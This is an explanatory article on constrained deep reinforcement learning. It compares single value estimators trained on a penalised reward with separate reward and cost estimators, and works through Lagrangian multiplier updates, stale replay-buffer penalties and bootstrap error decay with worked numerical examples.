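# Separate reward and cost value estimators in constrained deep reinforcement learning

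## What does a constrained agent have to estimate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. Engineers use it for robots that must not hit things, power grids that must stay stable, and automated driving. In the "deep" versions, neural networks estimate how much future reward and cost an action will lead to. A designer can use one network that predicts a weighted mix of reward and cost, or a separate network for each.

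A car that should drive fast and rarely collide makes a convenient example. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, trained such a car in a traffic simulator. At each time step the car observes a state: its own position and speed, the vehicles around it, the lanes open to it. It then picks an action from a short menu: change lane, adopt one of five target speeds between 0 and 14 metres per second, or carry on as before. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. After each action the car receives a reward, equal to its speed divided by its top speed, and a cost, which is 1 if it has just crashed and 0 otherwise. (The simulator also paid 100 points for reaching the goal and took away 100 for a crash or a wrong turn. The argument needs only the simpler version.)

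Later signals count for less than early ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead enters the total multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, the value Schmidt and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value, and a car that held its top speed forever would collect a total of 100. Write J_R for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy, J_C for the expected discounted sum of costs, and b for the budget. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

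maximise J_R over all policies, subject to J_C ≤ b.

The constraint applies to the average cost over trips, so a single crash does not violate it. If a crash ends the trip, a trip's undiscounted cost is 1 with a crash and 0 without one, and the average is the probability of crashing. Schmidt and colleagues set their threshold at 0.001, or one crash per thousand trips.

### From a budget to a multiplier

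Ordinary reinforcement learning has no way to set a limit on cost, so the common approach is to train the agent on a penalised reward, r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost, and the multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. If λ is too low, a car trained this way speeds and crashes, and if λ is too high, it crawls.

The cost limit alone doesn't determine the right λ. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight benchmark tasks, with ten runs per setting. The best value depended on both the task and the cost limit. In their tests of a self-adjusting multiplier, the effect of loosening the limit also differed between tasks. On a navigation task, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the average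 return from 6.6 to 22.8, with costs slightly above the looser limit. For a hopping robot with a speed constraint, raising the limit from 25 to 400 barely changed the return, from 1682.5 to 1682.9.

The standard remedy is to let the algorithm find λ. It comes from the Lagrangian, a device from optimisation theory that turns a constraint into a price:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R − λ(J_C − b).

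This expresses the original problem because, if a policy exceeds the cost budget, J_C − b is positive and increasing λ lowers the expression without limit, so no such policy can be optimal. For a policy within budget, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves J_R. For any fixed λ, the term λb is constant, so maximising the expression over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc.

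Algorithms therefore alternate. They improve the policy for the current λ, measure the cost, and then move λ by a small step of size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − b)).

Overspending raises the price of cost and underspending lowers it. The floor at zero prevents the agent from ever earning a bonus for crashing. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, apply the rule in this form, with the cost of the latest episode in place of J_C. (Some methods replace it with a controller borrowed from control engineering.)

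*How to Learn from Risk* starts λ at 100, sets η to 1, and updates λ every 2,000 time steps. If 5 of the last 100 trips ended in a crash, λ rises by 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049. If none did, it falls by 0.001. A training run of two million steps contains 1,000 updates, so even with no crashes at all, λ would fall only from 100 to 99, which is too little to correct a starting value that is much too high.

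In the convergence theory, as Spoor and colleagues recount it, the multiplier λ changes slowly so that it is almost constant while the policy and its value estimates adapt on a faster timescale. In practice, all three change at once, and the value estimates can lag behind λ.

### What the zero-duality-gap result guarantees

An algorithm that fixes λ, finds the best policy for it and then adjusts λ is solving the dual problem, which swaps the original order and takes the minimum over λ of the maximum over policies. In general, the dual's optimal value is only an upper bound on the original problem's, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within the budget (Slater's condition).

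The proof represents each policy by how often, with discounting, it visits each state and takes each action there. J_R and J_C are linear in these frequencies, and mixing two policies' frequencies in a weighted average always gives the frequencies of some policy. The problem is awkward when posed over policies, but it can therefore be written as a linear programme over frequencies.

For example, suppose the car has a fast policy with J_R = 90 and J_C = 0.10, a careful one with J_R = 60 and J_C = 0, and a budget of 0.05. Tossing a fair coin before each trip to choose between them gives J_R = 75 and J_C = 0.05, the best result the budget allows. The dual problem gives the same value. The Lagrangian is 90 − 0.05λ for the fast policy and 60 + 0.05λ for the careful one, and the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 300, where both are 75. If the car could not mix the policies,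 its best result within the budget would be J_R = 60, leaving a duality gap of 15.

The theorem assumes that the maximum is taken over every possible policy and that the algorithm reaches it exactly, but Paternain and colleagues note that their result gives no procedure for doing so. For policies that a neural network represents with some error ε, they bound the loss by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They also tested exact and approximate optimisation on a grid where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when a shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each λ. It shrank more slowly with a single approximate policy improvement per update, and their theory guarantees only that it will end up near zero in that case. The theorem also assumes that the environment has one fixed set of transition probabilities.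 *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the agent must plan for a range of them, and the gap there is positive unless the range shrinks to a point.

Even with a zero duality gap, the best multiplier also may not identify a policy that meets the constraint. At λ = 300, the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian, so an agent that knows the best multiplier still has no reason to choose between the two with a fair coin. Slightly below 300 it always drives fast, and slightly above it always drives carefully. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-state problem with this property, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. Under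 the usual updates, the multipliers kept rising and falling and the policy kept switching. The agent met the requirement on average over time, but none of the individual policies it used did. In the paper's run with gradual policy updates, one multiplier crossed its switching point at about trial 382,000, and the policy switched at about trial 390,000, after the agent had relearned what to do. λ may therefore never settle, even late in training, and the agent has to keep updating anything it has learned that depends on λ.

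### Q-values and bootstrap targets

To choose between overtaking and staying put, the car has to estimate the future reward and cost of each action. The reward value Q_R(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future reward if the car takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The cost value Q_C(s, a) is the same sum for cost.

Waiting until the end of every trip to learn these sums would be slow. Most algorithms use a shortcut called bootstrapping: they take one observed step and let the network's own estimate stand in for everything after it. In Q-learning, the classic method of this kind, the bootstrap target for a single reward signal is

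r + γ × (the highest Q-value available in the next state).

If the car is moving at 0.7 of its top speed, r = 0.7. Suppose the current estimates for the next state are 52 for holding speed, 55 for accelerating and 48 for braking. The target is then 0.7 + 0.99 × 55 = 55.15. If the old estimate was 54 and the learning step is 0.1, the new estimate is 54 + 0.1 × 1.15 = 54.115. When the trip ends, the target is just the last signal, because there is no future value to add. A crash that ends the trip therefore gives a cost estimator a target of 1.

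With such targets, value estimates spread backwards from later states to earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a row of three cells, a reward of 1 beyond the last, γ = 0.9 and a learning step of 1. After one episode, the correct move in the last cell has an estimated value of 1. After the second, the correct move in the middle cell has 0.9, and after the third, the correct move in the first cell has 0.81. The estimated cost of a crash spreads back the same way, and so do errors, because each estimate is used to compute the target for the cell before it.

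A table can hold the values for three cells, but traffic has far too many states, so a neural network has to generalise from the ones it has seen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced deep Q-learning, which trains such a network on past transitions drawn at random from a replay buffer. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the signals received and the next state. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits the idea of replay to Lin in 1992 and gives two reasons for it. Mixing old and recent experience breaks up the correlation between consecutive samples, and a rare event can be used in more than one update. The second reason matters a good deal for a car that seldom crashes.

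When a value network bootstraps, each update to the network also shifts the targets it is training towards, which Murphy describes as "chasing its own tail". The usual fix is to take the next-state values from a target network, which is a separate copy of the value network. The algorithm either freezes this copy and refreshes it at intervals (every 10,000 steps in the driving experiments) or updates it as a slow moving average of the live network. This makes learning more stable, but Murphy notes that estimates can still diverge when learning combines function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a different policy.

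### Whose future does the value describe?

A Q-value assumes that the agent follows some policy after the first action, and this policy can differ from the one that produced the data. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) distinguishes on-policy learning, in which the agent collects data with the policy it is improving, from off-policy learning, in which the data can come from another policy. A replay buffer requires off-policy learning because most of its data comes from earlier versions of the agent.

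The difference affects safety, as *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) illustrates with a walk along a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and it moves randomly 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning, which is off-policy, assumes the best action at every later step. It learns the values of the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent's random moves occasionally send it over. Sarsa, which is on-policy, accounts for the random moves and learns a longer, safer route, so it scores better during training. Each method's values are correct for the future behavior it assumes, and an estimate of crash risk depends heavily on that assumption.

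Q-learning also has to compare every action to find the best one. This is easy when the car chooses from a fixed set of lane changes and target speeds, but impossible when it controls a steering angle that can take any value in a range. Actor–critic methods avoid this problem by adding a second network. The actor is a policy network that outputs an action or a distribution over actions, and the critic is a value network that estimates how good the actor's choice is. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a search through policies guided by a learned value.

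Actor–critic methods can be on-policy or off-policy. PPO, which Spoor and colleagues used, is on-policy and updates on fresh data. Off-policy actor–critics keep a replay buffer, as deep Q-learning does, so they keep learning from transitions that the car collected when λ had a different value.

### One value or two?

Suppose staying in lane has Q_R = 50 and Q_C = 0.01, and overtaking has Q_R = 56 and Q_C = 0.05. At λ = 100, the combined score Q_R − λQ_C is 49 for staying and 51 for overtaking, so the car overtakes. A network trained directly on the penalised reward r − 100c would, for the same policy, converge to the same scores, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. At λ = 200, the scores become 48 for staying and 46 for overtaking, so the car should stay in its lane.

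A constrained agent can learn one value for the weighted sum of reward and cost, or a separate value for each. Both designs are in use, and both have been called SafeDQN. Schmidt and colleagues gave that name to an algorithm that trains separate networks for reward and cost and combines their estimates when the car acts. Girstl and colleagues use it for a baseline with a single estimator trained on the penalised reward. For a fixed λ and a given policy, the two designs would agree on every action if they had learned their values perfectly. In practice, λ changes throughout training and the learned values are never perfect, so the designs can disagree.

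## What goes wrong when one network learns the weighted sum?

Whenever λ changes, a single estimator has to learn a different function, but the old transitions in the replay buffer and the estimator's own earlier predictions still reflect the previous λ. Programmers can fix the transitions with a small change to the buffer, but the influence of the earlier predictions fades only slowly.

### Old penalties in the replay buffer

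The simplest approach is to change only the reward signal. After each action, the program computes r − λc with the current λ and stores that one number in a buffer. If the car crashes at 0.7 of its top speed while λ = 100, the program stores 0.7 − 100 = −99.3. If λ later rises to 200, the crash should count as −199.3, but the buffer still holds −99.3, and the program can't work out the right value from that number alone. On-policy methods such as PPO avoid this problem, as Schmidt and colleagues point out, but deep Q-learning does not.

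A network trained on such a buffer learns values for a blend of old and new multipliers. In the earlier example, staying in lane has Q_R = 50 and Q_C = 0.01, and overtaking has Q_R = 56 and Q_C = 0.05. Suppose λ has risen from 100 to 200 and 60% of the transitions for every state and action predate the rise. The network then learns values for λ = 140, which are 48.6 for staying and 49.0 for overtaking. The car therefore overtakes, although it should stay in lane at λ = 200.

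The proportion of outdated penalties is unlikely to be the same everywhere, and the bias probably makes the network underestimate the penalty for crashing. λ rises because the car crashes too often, and the car should crash less after the rise. Most crashes in the buffer would then date from when λ was low, so the penalty would be most out of date on crashes, where it matters most. A buffer of a million transitions takes a million new steps to replace its old contents.

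Storing the weighted reward does no harm if the weights never change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained controllers to cool servers with outside air in a hot, humid climate, using little energy while keeping the air below set temperature and humidity limits. Their first controller had constant penalty weights and stored one weighted reward per transition in its replay buffer. Their second controller adjusts its two weights during training, so its buffer stores the energy reward and the two costs separately.

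Some algorithms keep old multipliers on purpose. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) evolve a population of actors, each with its own multiplier, and train one further agent on everything the population collects. Their buffer stores r, c and the λ of the actor that gathered the transition, and the training target uses that stored λ. Targets in one batch can therefore weight the same cost differently, but the critic receives only the state and the action, so it has no input that distinguishes the weights. Hu and colleagues wanted this variety, and they report better results than several existing algorithms on simulated robots with a torque limit. Their ablations tested two other parts of the method, the ranking of actors and a separate buffer of past episode costs, so it isn't clear whether the stored multipliers helped or hurt.

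### What relabelling leaves behind

Relabelling means storing r and c separately and computing r − λc with the current λ each time the network trains on a transition. In the second data-centre controller, the target for a sampled transition is

r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ + γ × (the highest value the target network gives in the next state),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the latest multipliers, whatever they were when the transition was collected. This costs one extra stored number per constraint, and it removes the stale penalties completely.

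Schmidt and colleagues considered relabelling and rejected it. They write that it fixes the staleness but "still introduces considerable estimation errors" whenever λ changes. They don't derive the error, but it comes from the bootstrap target. Relabelling corrects only the first part of the target, the observed signal. The rest is the network's own estimate of everything that happens afterwards, which it learned under the old λ.

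A case with no reward and a steady cost shows how much this matters. Suppose every step costs 0.1 on average, whatever the agent does, and γ = 0.99. Then Q_C = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. At λ = 1, the network has correctly learned a value of −10 everywhere. Now λ rises to 2, so the right value is −20. The relabelled target is

−2 × 0.1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10.1.

The value has to move by 10, but the target has moved by only 0.1. Longer training on this target won't help, because the target is wrong. Once the network has learned −10.1 and the algorithm has copied its weights into the target network, the next target is −10.199.

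### How quickly the error fades

The general case works the same way. Hold the policy fixed, and let the network start with the correct values for the old multiplier, Q_R − λQ_C. If the multiplier rises by Δλ, the correct values become Q_R − (λ + Δλ)Q_C. The network's values are then too high by

e₀(s, a) = Δλ · Q_C(s, a).

So when λ rises, the network is too optimistic about costly actions. When λ falls it is too pessimistic.

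Now replace every value with its relabelled one-step target, an operation called a backup. The new estimate is the average of r − (λ + Δλ)c + γ·Q_k(s′, a′), where Q_k is the estimate after k backups and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The correct values satisfy the same equation with themselves on both sides. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels r and c, which leaves

e_{k+1}(s, a) = γ × (the average of e_k(s′, a′)).

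Each backup thus multiplies the error by γ and moves it one step into the future. After k of them,

e_k(s, a) = Δλ × (γ^k c_k + γ^(k+1) c_{k+1} + …),

where c_t is the expected cost t steps from now. The network applies the new multiplier to the costs of the next k steps and the old one to everything beyond.

If the expected cost is the same at every step, this is exactly γ^k times the original error. In the steady-cost example, the error falls from 10 to 9.9 after one backup and 9.0 after ten. It takes 69 backups to halve the error and about 230 to reduce it to 1. Halving it would take seven backups at γ = 0.9 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

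The error disappears sooner when costs come early. If a risky manoeuvre causes a crash within five steps or not at all, five backups are enough to apply the new weight to all of its expected crash cost. The error lasts longer when a cost lies far ahead or never stops accumulating, as with wear on a motor.

Wrong values don't always lead to wrong actions, because the agent only compares actions with one another. In the steady-cost example, every action has the same error, so the ranking is right even while the values are off by 10. But in the car example, when λ jumps from 100 to 200, the error is 1 for staying in lane and 5 for overtaking. The network still outputs 49 for staying and 51 for overtaking, so the car keeps overtaking. If both errors shrink as γ^k, the two scores meet at 48.5 when half of each error is gone, so the car stops overtaking after 69 backups.

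### The delay under published settings

Schmidt and colleagues' settings give a rough idea of how long backups take in practice. Their targets add up eight observed signals before they bootstrap, so one round of backups multiplies a steady-cost error by 0.99⁸, or about 0.923. Each round takes 10,000 steps, because the target network stays frozen for that long and the live network can at best fit targets that contain the frozen values. Nine rounds, or 90,000 steps, reduce the error to 0.485 of its original size. Since λ changes every 2,000 steps, it changes 45 times while the error halves.

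Schmidt and colleagues used these settings with separate estimators, so the calculation describes a hypothetical single estimator trained in the same way. It also idealises in two respects:

- The policy stays fixed. In Q-learning it changes along with the values, and the exact formula no longer holds. The largest error, measured against the best achievable values at the new λ, still shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each one-step backup.
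- The network fits every target perfectly. Between two copies it gets 2,500 updates on batches of 32 transitions, which may be too few for states it rarely sees. The error would then last longer.

The steady cost is an assumption too. If a trip always ended within 72 steps, nine rounds would remove the error entirely.

The error may not be large. Suppose λ rises by the same amount at every update. Each round removes part of the old error while five more updates add to it, and if the cost is steady, the error levels off at about 60 updates' worth of change in λ. The network then weights cost by roughly the λ of 120,000 steps earlier. If 5% of trips end in a crash, each update adds 0.049 to λ, so the network's multiplier trails by about 2.9 when the true one is around 100. Overtaking and staying differ by 0.04 in cost value, so the lag distorts their comparison by about 0.12, against a true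 gap of 2 points. An error this small would change the ranking only of actions that were nearly tied. Early in training, when half of all trips might end in a crash, the lag would be ten times as large and the distortion would be 1.2.

By this estimate, whether the error is "considerable" depends on how fast λ changes relative to how fast the network bootstraps. Schmidt and colleagues did not measure the error. They had no baseline that combined relabelling with a single estimator, and their only baseline with a changing multiplier, RCPO+, also used two critics.

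Other researchers have reached the same diagnosis. Girstl and colleagues say that in their own single-estimator baseline, a large change in λ forces the whole Q-function to adapt, which is slow. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a related reason for training separate critics, namely that a change in the multipliers abruptly changes the scale of the values a single critic has to predict. The car's penalty for a crash is about equal to its reward for one step at top speed when λ = 1, and a hundred times larger when λ = 100. *Why Dedicated Critics* (2026) proves that drift in the multipliers biases a single critic.

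The argument for separation is strongest where λ can jump. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add a proportional term to the usual update, so part of λ tracks how far the current cost exceeds the limit. With a proportional gain of 1, one of the values they tested, an episode cost 20 above the limit immediately adds about 20 to λ (before smoothing), and the increase disappears when the cost falls. In the steady-cost example, a jump of 20 would leave a single estimator wrong by 200. Stooke and colleagues train separate value networks for reward and cost "since λ may change rapidly". Their agents use PPO, so stale transitions can't be the reason.

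### Why some algorithms keep a single estimator

A single network requires less computation. Girstl and colleagues object that separate estimators must each relearn the same environment dynamics. And if λ changes slowly enough, a single network's error may be too small to matter.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, built their algorithm, RCPO, on that second point. RCPO has one critic, trained on r − λc, and the networks described in the paper end in a single output. The theory writes the critic's value as a function of both λ and the state, but the network receives only the state, so it has to relearn its values as λ changes. (*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2018, took the other route for rewards with shifting weights and made the network's output depend on the weights.)

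Tessler and colleagues wanted to handle constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. The value of such a constraint doesn't satisfy the recursive equation that bootstrapping needs, so they trained the critic on the discounted cost instead and updated λ using samples of the real constraint. Errors in the critic can change what the policy does, but they don't directly affect the update of λ.

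The convergence proof requires λ to change slowest, as the theory generally does, and also requires the critic to learn faster than the policy. This gives the error from each change in λ time to fade. The experiments come close to this. For the simulated robots, λ started at 0 with a learning rate of 0.0000005, against 0.00015 for the critic. Suppose a robot uses torque of 0.30 per step when the limit is 0.25. Its discounted cost is 30 at γ = 0.99, so one update of λ creates an error of 0.0000005 × 0.05 × 30. That is less than a millionth, while the robots' total rewards ranged from tens to thousands.

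RCPO's critic can also adjust to a new multiplier faster than the deep Q-network in the earlier calculation, because a target contains less of the old multiplier when more of it comes from observed signals. On the robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation, which blends targets that bootstrap after one step, two steps, three steps and so on, with each weight 0.95 times the one before. If the critic trains on these blended targets, as is usual, each round multiplies a steady-cost error by about 0.83, so four rounds roughly halve it.

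The results show that a single critic can be good enough. With torque limited to 25%, RCPO's final torque use was between 15.2% and 26.7% on six robots, within the limit on three of them and close to it on the rest. On the running robot HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, while an agent with λ fixed at 0.1 used 13.9% and earned nothing. On the two-legged Walker2d, however, RCPO earned 592 at 25.2% torque, while an agent with no penalty earned 3,364 at 24.6%. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that task as an exception. They compared RCPO with fixed penalties and, in a small grid world, with a method that used sampled returns instead of a critic. In the grid world, RCPO converged faster and varied less between runs. None of these comparisons included separate critics, so they can't show whether using a single critic hurt performance, or by how much, on Walker2d or any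 other task.

Changing the multiplier λ slowly to protect a single estimator can let the agent exceed the cost limit for longer. Stooke and colleagues point out that an agent may go through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. They varied the learning rate of λ over a wide range on a simulated four-legged robot task. Slow rates produced large, long swings in cost. Faster rates shrank the swings until they disappeared, but the agent also earned less reward. The experiment used separate reward and cost critics, so the loss of reward doesn't come from a single network lagging behind λ. Stooke and colleagues attribute it to wild fluctuations in λ.

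The data-centre controller of Le and colleagues relies on the same separation of speeds. It updates both multipliers at every training step, but with a smaller step size than the network's. The convergence conditions they cite require the ratio of the two step sizes to go to zero, but their experiments keep both step sizes constant, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The adaptive controller saved more energy and broke the limits less often than its predecessor with constant weights. This result supports adjusting the weights, but it doesn't show how many networks to use, since both controllers have a single estimator.

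In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) kept a single estimator under less favourable conditions. They trained a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up, with the reward set to zero and the whole task written as constraints. Twelve constraints apply to the final pose of the legs, and others are against falling over or hitting the floor. All the multipliers start at zero, so every action initially has a value of zero, and everything the critic later has to predict comes from the multipliers' growth. With separate estimators, each constraint would need its own value estimate.

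QRSAC-Lagrangian, the algorithm from Ishihara and colleagues, stores the constraint signals separately and relabels the stored data with the current multipliers during training. They expected the moving targets to make ordinary value estimates unstable, so they used a quantile critic, which predicts a spread of possible totals instead of one average. The published network has 32 outputs, one for each of 32 points of the distribution. This implies that it learns one distribution for the weighted sum, with no separate output for each constraint.

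These settings give the critic more time than the driving settings would. The algorithm updates the multipliers every 5,000 steps, and each training step moves the target network 0.5% of the way towards the live one. If the cost is steady, the targets are one-step and the live network always fits its target, the error shrinks by a fraction 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per step. It halves in about 14,000 steps, during which the multipliers change two or three times.

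In simulation, QRSAC-Lagrangian learned to stand up faster than SAC-Lagrangian, a version with an ordinary critic, and the two ended at a similar level. The same ordering appeared on a pendulum-balancing task. Ishihara and colleagues conclude that quantiles help when the targets move. That may be right, but they did not repeat the comparison with fixed multipliers, where a quantile critic might also have learned faster. A quantile critic also doesn't remove the source of the error, because the target still combines a relabelled signal with the network's predicted distribution for the next state, which it learned under the old multipliers.

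## How do separate estimators work, and do they do better?

The way round this problem is to keep λ out of the training targets altogether. The agent stores each transition as (s, a, r, c, s′), exactly as it would for relabelling, but it trains one network on the rewards and another on the costs. It multiplies cost by λ only at the end, when it scores an action or improves its policy. The two bootstrap targets are

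r + γ · Q_R(s′, a′) for the reward estimator, and

c + γ · Q_C(s′, a′) for the cost estimator,

where a′ is the next action that the algorithm assumes. In the earlier example the reward target was 55.15. If the car doesn't crash and the target network gives 0.04 for future cost, the cost target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396. Both stay the same whether λ is 1 or 1,000. (λ can still affect which a′ the algorithm assumes, and the argument below fails if the two estimators assume different ones.)

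### Why the agent can combine the values afterwards

Fix a policy, and let Q_λ(s, a) stand for the value of the penalised reward, which is what a single estimator tries to learn. On any one trip, the discounted total of the penalised reward is

(r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + γ²(r₂ − λc₂) + …

Collecting the r terms and the c terms turns this into the trip's discounted reward minus λ times its discounted cost. Q_λ is the average of that quantity over all trips that start with action a in state s, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. So

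Q_λ(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a), for every λ.

The identity holds even when reward and cost are dependent, as when driving faster brings a car both more reward and more crashes. It requires finite totals, which bounded signals and γ < 1 ensure, and a λ that is the same at every step of the sum.

Two functions therefore give the combined value for any multiplier. In the steady-cost example, Q_C is 10, so the combined score changes from −10 to −20 as soon as λ goes from 1 to 2. The relabelled single estimator needed about 230 backups to get within 1 of the correct value. When λ jumps from 100 to 200, the car with separate estimators stops overtaking at its next decision, whereas the single estimator took 69 backups.

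The correction is exact only for the policy whose values the estimators have learned. Once the new λ changes how the car drives, both estimates start to go out of date, and the networks relearn the values at the usual speed.

If λ never changes, separate estimators have no advantage over a single one, at least when the values are stored in a table. Suppose both designs start from zero and use the same transitions, next actions and step size α. The separate estimators add α(r + γQ_R(s′, a′) − Q_R(s, a)) and α(c + γQ_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a)) to their entries. The first update minus λ times the second is exactly the update that a single estimator makes for r − λc. Q_R − λQ_C therefore equals the single estimator's value after every update, even early on when all the values are still wrong. Neural networks break this exact match because they respond nonlinearly to training. But any advantage of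 separate estimators must come from changes in λ or from how networks fit their training signals, and experiments often don't distinguish these two effects.

The identity also holds only for averages. A designer who wants to limit the cost of the worst 1% of trips can't use it, because the trips with the worst penalised total aren't necessarily the ones with the highest cost.

Separate reward and cost networks can use different discount factors. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines one for each constraint in its notation, although its published settings list a single value for each environment. If a crash ends the trip, a cost estimator with γ = 1 learns the probability of crashing, which is easier than a discounted value to compare with a limit of one crash per thousand trips. When the discount factors differ, the combined score is no longer the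 value of any single penalised reward, but the agent can still use it to rank actions.

### The actor–critic version

A Q-learning car computes the combined score for each available action and takes the one with the highest score. An actor–critic agent adjusts its actor to output actions with higher combined scores.

In PPO and similar methods, the critics usually estimate V(s), the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's own actions in state s. The policy update then makes actions with a positive advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one critic for reward and one for cost as the usual arrangement in safe actor–critic learning. A positive cost advantage means that an action has a higher cost than the policy's average in that state, so the policy should take it less often.

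Advantages combine in the same way as values, as A_R − λA_C. In the car example, staying in lane has Q_R = 50 and Q_C = 0.01, and overtaking has Q_R = 56 and Q_C = 0.05. If the car overtakes half the time, V_R = 53 and V_C = 0.03, so overtaking has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 0.02. Its combined advantage is 3 − 2 = 1 at λ = 100 and 3 − 4 = −1 at λ = 200. The first policy update after λ jumps from 100 to 200 therefore makes the car less likely to overtake.

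A stale single critic probably does less damage here than in Q-learning. If V(s) is wrong, the mistake is the same for every action in s, so it adds noise to the update without favouring any action. Errors in the values of later states can bias the update, because which states come later depends on the action. With the blend of targets that Tessler and colleagues used, the value of the next state has a weight of only about 5%. The rest falls on states further ahead, and by then the agent has observed more of the actual costs.

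Authors who use separate critics give different reasons for them. Stooke and colleagues, whose λ can jump within a single update, presented their two value networks as a departure from earlier work that used one. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the scale of the values as its reason. Its agents are video-game characters that navigate to a goal under up to five constraints, such as staying out of lava, keeping a marker in view and not running out of energy. With K constraints, an agent has K + 1 critics, one for the reward and one for each constraint, and each critic only has to follow changes in the agent's behaviour.

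The underlying algorithm, soft actor–critic (SAC), adds a small bonus for unpredictable actions to its value targets. The pseudocode for these agents oddly adds this bonus to every critic's target, including those for cost, so when the actor subtracts the weighted costs, it also subtracts their bonuses. The more weight the constraints have, the less the agent gains from acting unpredictably later on, and past a certain point acting unpredictably counts against it. A single estimator would count the bonus once, at full weight. The effect may be minor because the bonus's coefficient starts at 0.02, but a designer who adds anything to the training targets should add it to only one critic's target.

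In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) swapped the usual roles of reward and cost. Their robots have to reach a minimum reward at the lowest cost, so the multiplier weights reward. The multiplier can also differ from state to state, which makes separate values necessary. They score an action by λ(s)Q_R(s, a) − Q_C(s, a), up to a term that is the same for every action, so the present state's multiplier applies to all future reward. A single estimator trained on λ(s)r − c would weight each future reward by the multiplier of the state in which it arrives. These quantities differ because the identity requires the same λ for the whole trip.

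More recent engineering papers follow the same pattern. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PPO with one value function for the task and another for power use, and combines their advantages using λ. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) uses one critic for the reward and others for voltage and line-loading risks in an electricity network. The stated reason for separating them is that the critics' targets then don't depend on the multipliers, as derived above.

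### Keeping the policy updates a sensible size

Separate critics remove λ from the value estimates, but λ still multiplies the cost term in the policy gradient, g_R − λg_C, where g_R and g_C are the gradients of J_R and J_C. Raising λ from 1 to 100 makes that term a hundred times as large, so a learning rate that worked at λ = 1 may now change the policy far too much.

Stooke and colleagues divide the policy objective by 1 + λ:

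(J_R − λJ_C) / (1 + λ) = (1 − u)J_R − uJ_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The two weights now sum to 1, so the gradient is never longer than the longer of g_R and g_C. At λ = 0 the policy learns from reward alone, at λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 100 cost has 99% of the weight. Stooke and colleagues also applied the rescaling to their traditional Lagrangian baselines, so the rescaling doesn't explain their method's advantage.

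Bohez and colleagues use the same formula with the roles of reward and cost reversed. They had found that λ can grow very large early in training, before the robot has learned to meet its constraint. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to several constraints with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. With one constraint, the weights reduce to 1 − u and u.

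The same paper tests what happens without such a limit. The agent first trained for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint (never touch the ground), then for 2.5 million under a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the critic's training error diverged and performance collapsed. With the softmax, λ and the training error stayed bounded. The agents had separate critics, whose targets don't contain λ, so λ must have affected the critics indirectly. A huge λ probably made the policy change in large steps, and the critics had to keep re-evaluating it. Separate critics may therefore need a limit on the size of policy updates to work well.

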